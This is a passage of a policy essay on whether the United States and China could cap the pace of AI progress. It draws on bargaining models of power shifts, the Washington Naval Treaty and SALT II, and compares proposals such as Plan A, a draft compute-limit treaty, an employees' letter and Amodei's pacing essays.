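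A harder problem is that one resource may produce both benefits and power. Chadefaux notes that China might be unwilling to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. Similarly, AI chips can help design both medicines and weapons. Fearon found that bargaining over such resources stays peaceful as long as power changes smoothly, but Chadefaux shows that this also requires both states to value the future equally. A declining state asks for a large share now so that it will still be strong later. A patient rising state can agree, because its growth will make up for the loss, but an impatient one may refuse, and war can follow.

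Other countries and domestic politics can also prevent a deal. If China slowed its AI programme to reassure the United States, it would become weaker against every other rival too. A leader who gives up some of the country's power may also lose office or be killed for it. In 1930, a Japanese nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi after his government signed a naval treaty that many on the right considered treason.

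### How slow is slow enough

Krainin's condition for war also gives a minimum time for a rise. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now, p_T its chance T years from now, d the cost of war and δ the yearly discount factor. A peaceful deal remains possible only if

T ≥ ln[p_T / (p + d / (1 − d))] / ln(1 / δ).

In the earlier example, where the rising state starts with a one-in-three chance, war destroys 20 per cent of the stake and the discount factor is 0.96, the rise to 62 per cent had to take at least about eighteen months. A rise to 90 per cent would have to take about 10.6 years. The answer changes greatly with the cost of war:

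| Cost of war | Minimum time for a rise to 62% | Minimum time for a rise to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6 years | 20.7 years |
| 10% | 8.2 years | 17.3 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 10.6 years |
| 30% | None | 4.1 years |
| 40% | None | None |

These inputs are illustrative, so the numbers in the table are not suitable for use in a treaty. Nobody can measure the chance that the United States or China would win a war, and the result also depends heavily on how patient the states are. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the stake, raising the discount factor from 0.96 to 0.98 would double the two minimum times to about 3 and 21 years, while lowering it to 0.9 would reduce them to about seven months and four years. The times are also only minimums, since states can fail to reach a deal even when one is possible.

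A pause in AI progress does less than a slowdown that delays the end of one state's rise by the same amount. Suppose that state's chance of winning a war would grow from one in three to 62 per cent over ten months. If the states first stop all AI progress for eight months, the same ten-month rise lies ahead when they resume, so the rival has as much reason to fight as before. If they instead spread the rise evenly over eighteen months, the rival's reason to fight weakens along the way, because the rising state is already stronger and less of the rise remains. A pause therefore helps only if the states use it to change something, for example to set up inspections or agree on a slower rate.

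### What happened to earlier limits on pace

After the First World War, the United States announced it would build a navy "second to none", and Japan was expanding its fleet too. Britain had the largest navy but could not expect to stay ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Chadefaux reports that the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

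The treaty also limited the pace of construction. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to start any battleships for ten years. After that, they could replace each old ship on a set schedule, normally once it was 20 years old. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of 1936.

Competition moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The 1930 agreement set ceilings for them too. Japan grew unhappy with its smaller share and demanded equality. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. Britain began building two battleships the next day, and Japan began the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, later in 1937.

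The holiday on building battleships lasted almost fifteen years, so rivals can sometimes limit how fast they build an important weapon for long enough to matter. But battleships were hard to hide, and the holiday ended when one party would no longer accept a fixed lower limit.

SALT II limited the pace of technological change more directly. Until the end of 1985, each side could test and deploy only one new type of light land-based long-range missile. It could modernise an existing type only if the missile's length, diameter, weight and payload stayed within 5 per cent of the original.

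The United States used its allowance for the MX, which first flew in 1983. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type but also tested the SS-25, which it called an improved version of an older missile, the SS-13. The American government said the SS-25's payload was far too large for it to count as an improved SS-13 and accused the Soviet Union of a violation. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had underestimated the older missile's payload. It deployed the SS-25 anyway, and the two sides had not settled the dispute when the United States abandoned SALT II in 1986.

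A limit on new AI models could cause the same argument over what counts as new. Companies often improve a model after its first release, and they choose when to give it a new name. This could make the argument harder to settle than it is for missiles, because both sides can at least measure a missile's length.

### Four proposals for AI

The best-developed plan to slow AI is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads. In its scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence altogether, perhaps for decades. The other two proposals, both from inside the AI industry in 2026, are a letter from employees called "Pacing the Frontier" and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026).

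| Proposal | What it would limit | By how much | Who would check | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves | Superintelligence in about 2040 instead of 2030 | Each government checks the other's data centres | No government |
| Draft treaty | Training, large groups of chips and some research | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | A technical body and national intelligence services | No government |
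| Employees' letter | The pace of automated AI development | No figure | Not specified | More than 1,200 employees, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's essay | The rate of "unchecked AI progress" | No figure, but he hopes for an extra year or two | Outside evaluators inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI, but only to admit evaluators |

According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, under Plan A the two countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and stop training new models, then resume training after long negotiations. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the next steps. Companies would publish how they train their models, which should let others catch up. In the mid-2030s, AI would reach the level of the best human experts and stay there until researchers knew how to control more capable AI.

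Progress would still be very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, countries use tradable permits for computing power to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough to declare, and that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. They put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent.

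Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Anyone could carry out a run below 10²² operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be banned. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers could no longer train a model on that scale. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for this, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

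An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs appeared on 28 July. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, ask the American government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Willison quotes it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't call for a stop or even a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter has broad support, but it asks for the ability to slow down, which is much easier to endorse than an actual limit.

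In a September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then coordinate on limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could be worse for a rival state than no slowdown, because power would keep shifting while the rival saw less of the progress.

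Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law barring companies from using a much more capable model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. He would also let regulators block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not say what the thresholds should be.

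If each generation of models takes six months and all progress stops during the waiting period, a 90-day wait would stretch a twelve-month rise to eighteen months, just enough in the earlier example. A 60-day wait would stretch it to only sixteen months. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. By the same calculation, a 14-day wait would stretch the twelve-month rise by only about one month. The company describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. It also hasn't yet given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets, as Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second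 Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### How governments have responded

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of AI governance.

Later that month, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed the accord as similar to his first step, but it does not limit the pace of progress. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after meeting Xi in November still have no published content.

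As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly accepted a rate cap. Punto Informatico suggests that an American law on AI development may have a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it. Such a law would also bind only one of the two rivals.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²² by then.

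The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group of 16 would need about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Three years later, the same group could produce an equally capable model in less than two months. To compensate, the parties would have to reduce the permitted group from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues recognise that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers, and they consider such monitoring impractical and wrong.

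They therefore propose to restrict research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. These methods seem less reliable than counting chips, because researchers can have an important idea without special equipment.

Plan A would also slow research on algorithms, but companies would have to publish what they found. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic objected that publication could spread a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware. He proposed instead that the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories and keep the results secret. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it without telling each other.

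Capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers, don't have to be adjusted for better algorithms, because they apply no matter how a developer reached them. But a limit based on them depends on reliable tests, and METR's tasks became unreliable just when models began to improve fastest.

### Whose advantage a cap would freeze

If the United States and China could both double their AI computing power each year, the American lead would stay at about seven to one, but the absolute gap would grow eightfold in three years. Like Japan after 1922, China would then have a fixed share smaller than it thought it deserved.

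The parties could let the trailing state increase its computing power faster. If China could double its computing power each year while the United States could increase its own by only half, they would be equal in just under seven years. This would be slow enough for both sides to adjust, but the United States would have to voluntarily become the declining state.

Plan A is meant to reduce the leader's advantage through published research and the spread of AI to more companies and countries, whereas Amodei wants to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his support for a slowdown depends on China not overtaking the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In Chadefaux's model, a concession reassures the declining state because it reduces how much power will shift.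 A slowdown that preserves the American lead gives China more time, but little reason to expect better terms when it ends.

China might still accept such a slowdown if its leaders feared losing control of AI. Suppose a government expects to get 50 per cent of what is at stake, but thinks an unrestricted race has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. If a cap would halve that risk, the government would be better off with any share above about 47 per cent. A government could therefore accept slightly worse terms to reduce a shared danger, but it would not give up even those three points if it considered the danger remote.

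### What happens when the cap ends

A cap on AI progress can make later progress more dangerous if it leaves some inputs free to grow. Under Plan A, the countries would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while their computing power grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to building a city out of flammable material. If the deal broke down, companies could use all the new computing power to automate AI research at once.

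Suppose the speed of research grows only with the square root of computing power. If the deal ended in 2033, a hundred times as much computing power would make research ten times as fast, so a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. A power shift that had been slow enough for bargaining could then become far too fast, and a declining state that expected the deal to fail might attack before the deal ended.

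Kokotajlo proposes that if the deal fails, the computing power added since it was signed should be destroyed. After a hundredfold increase, this would remove 99 per cent of the total. 80,000 Hours gives two methods. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

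Using switches to disable data centres would restore something like the original balance, but only if both sides lost their new computing power. A government that secretly protected its own data centres could disable its rival's and gain a huge advantage. The switches would also make sabotage very easy, which leaves less surplus to bargain over. They are safest if each side is sure the other can respond in kind, as with nuclear weapons.

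The countries could avoid most of the problem by letting less computing power accumulate. A commenter who worked on the scenario would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and guesses that this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict both, but they concede that a country could still break out quickly using its existing chips, which the treaty would not require anyone to destroy.

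Ending limits on AI training could have a faster effect than ending the naval limits did. Britain began its new battleships the day after the naval limits expired, but the first took almost four years to enter service. Companies that already had the chips could start a previously forbidden training run within hours.

### Whether a cap needs less trust than other agreements

A rival that agrees to cap its AI progress can later cheat or leave the agreement. If the declining state accepted worse terms because of the cap, it then loses the protection the cap provided. Chadefaux's solution avoids this problem only for power that a state has already given up, and most AI proposals would let both sides keep their chips, researchers and existing models.

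The parties would also have to keep agreeing on the cap itself. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments could see each other's use of computing power, but has no procedures for making decisions. One government might conclude that AI was safe enough to resume faster progress while the other disagreed. Inspectors could confirm what each country was doing, but that would not resolve the disagreement.

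One reply is to begin without an agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Regulating first would require less trust, because the United States could speed up again if China did not follow. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause. Both could be right if Chinese companies can reach the frontier by copying but would find it much harder to move beyond it.

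Even a successful deal between the two countries might not last unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues expect that the next country would catch up within a couple of years unless the limits applied worldwide. Restraint towards one rival would then become a weakness towards another, as in Chadefaux's model with a third state.

How much rival states need to trust each other depends on what the cap covers. A government that broke a limit on training could benefit within weeks. If it broke a limit on building data centres or chip factories, its rival would have time to respond before construction finished.
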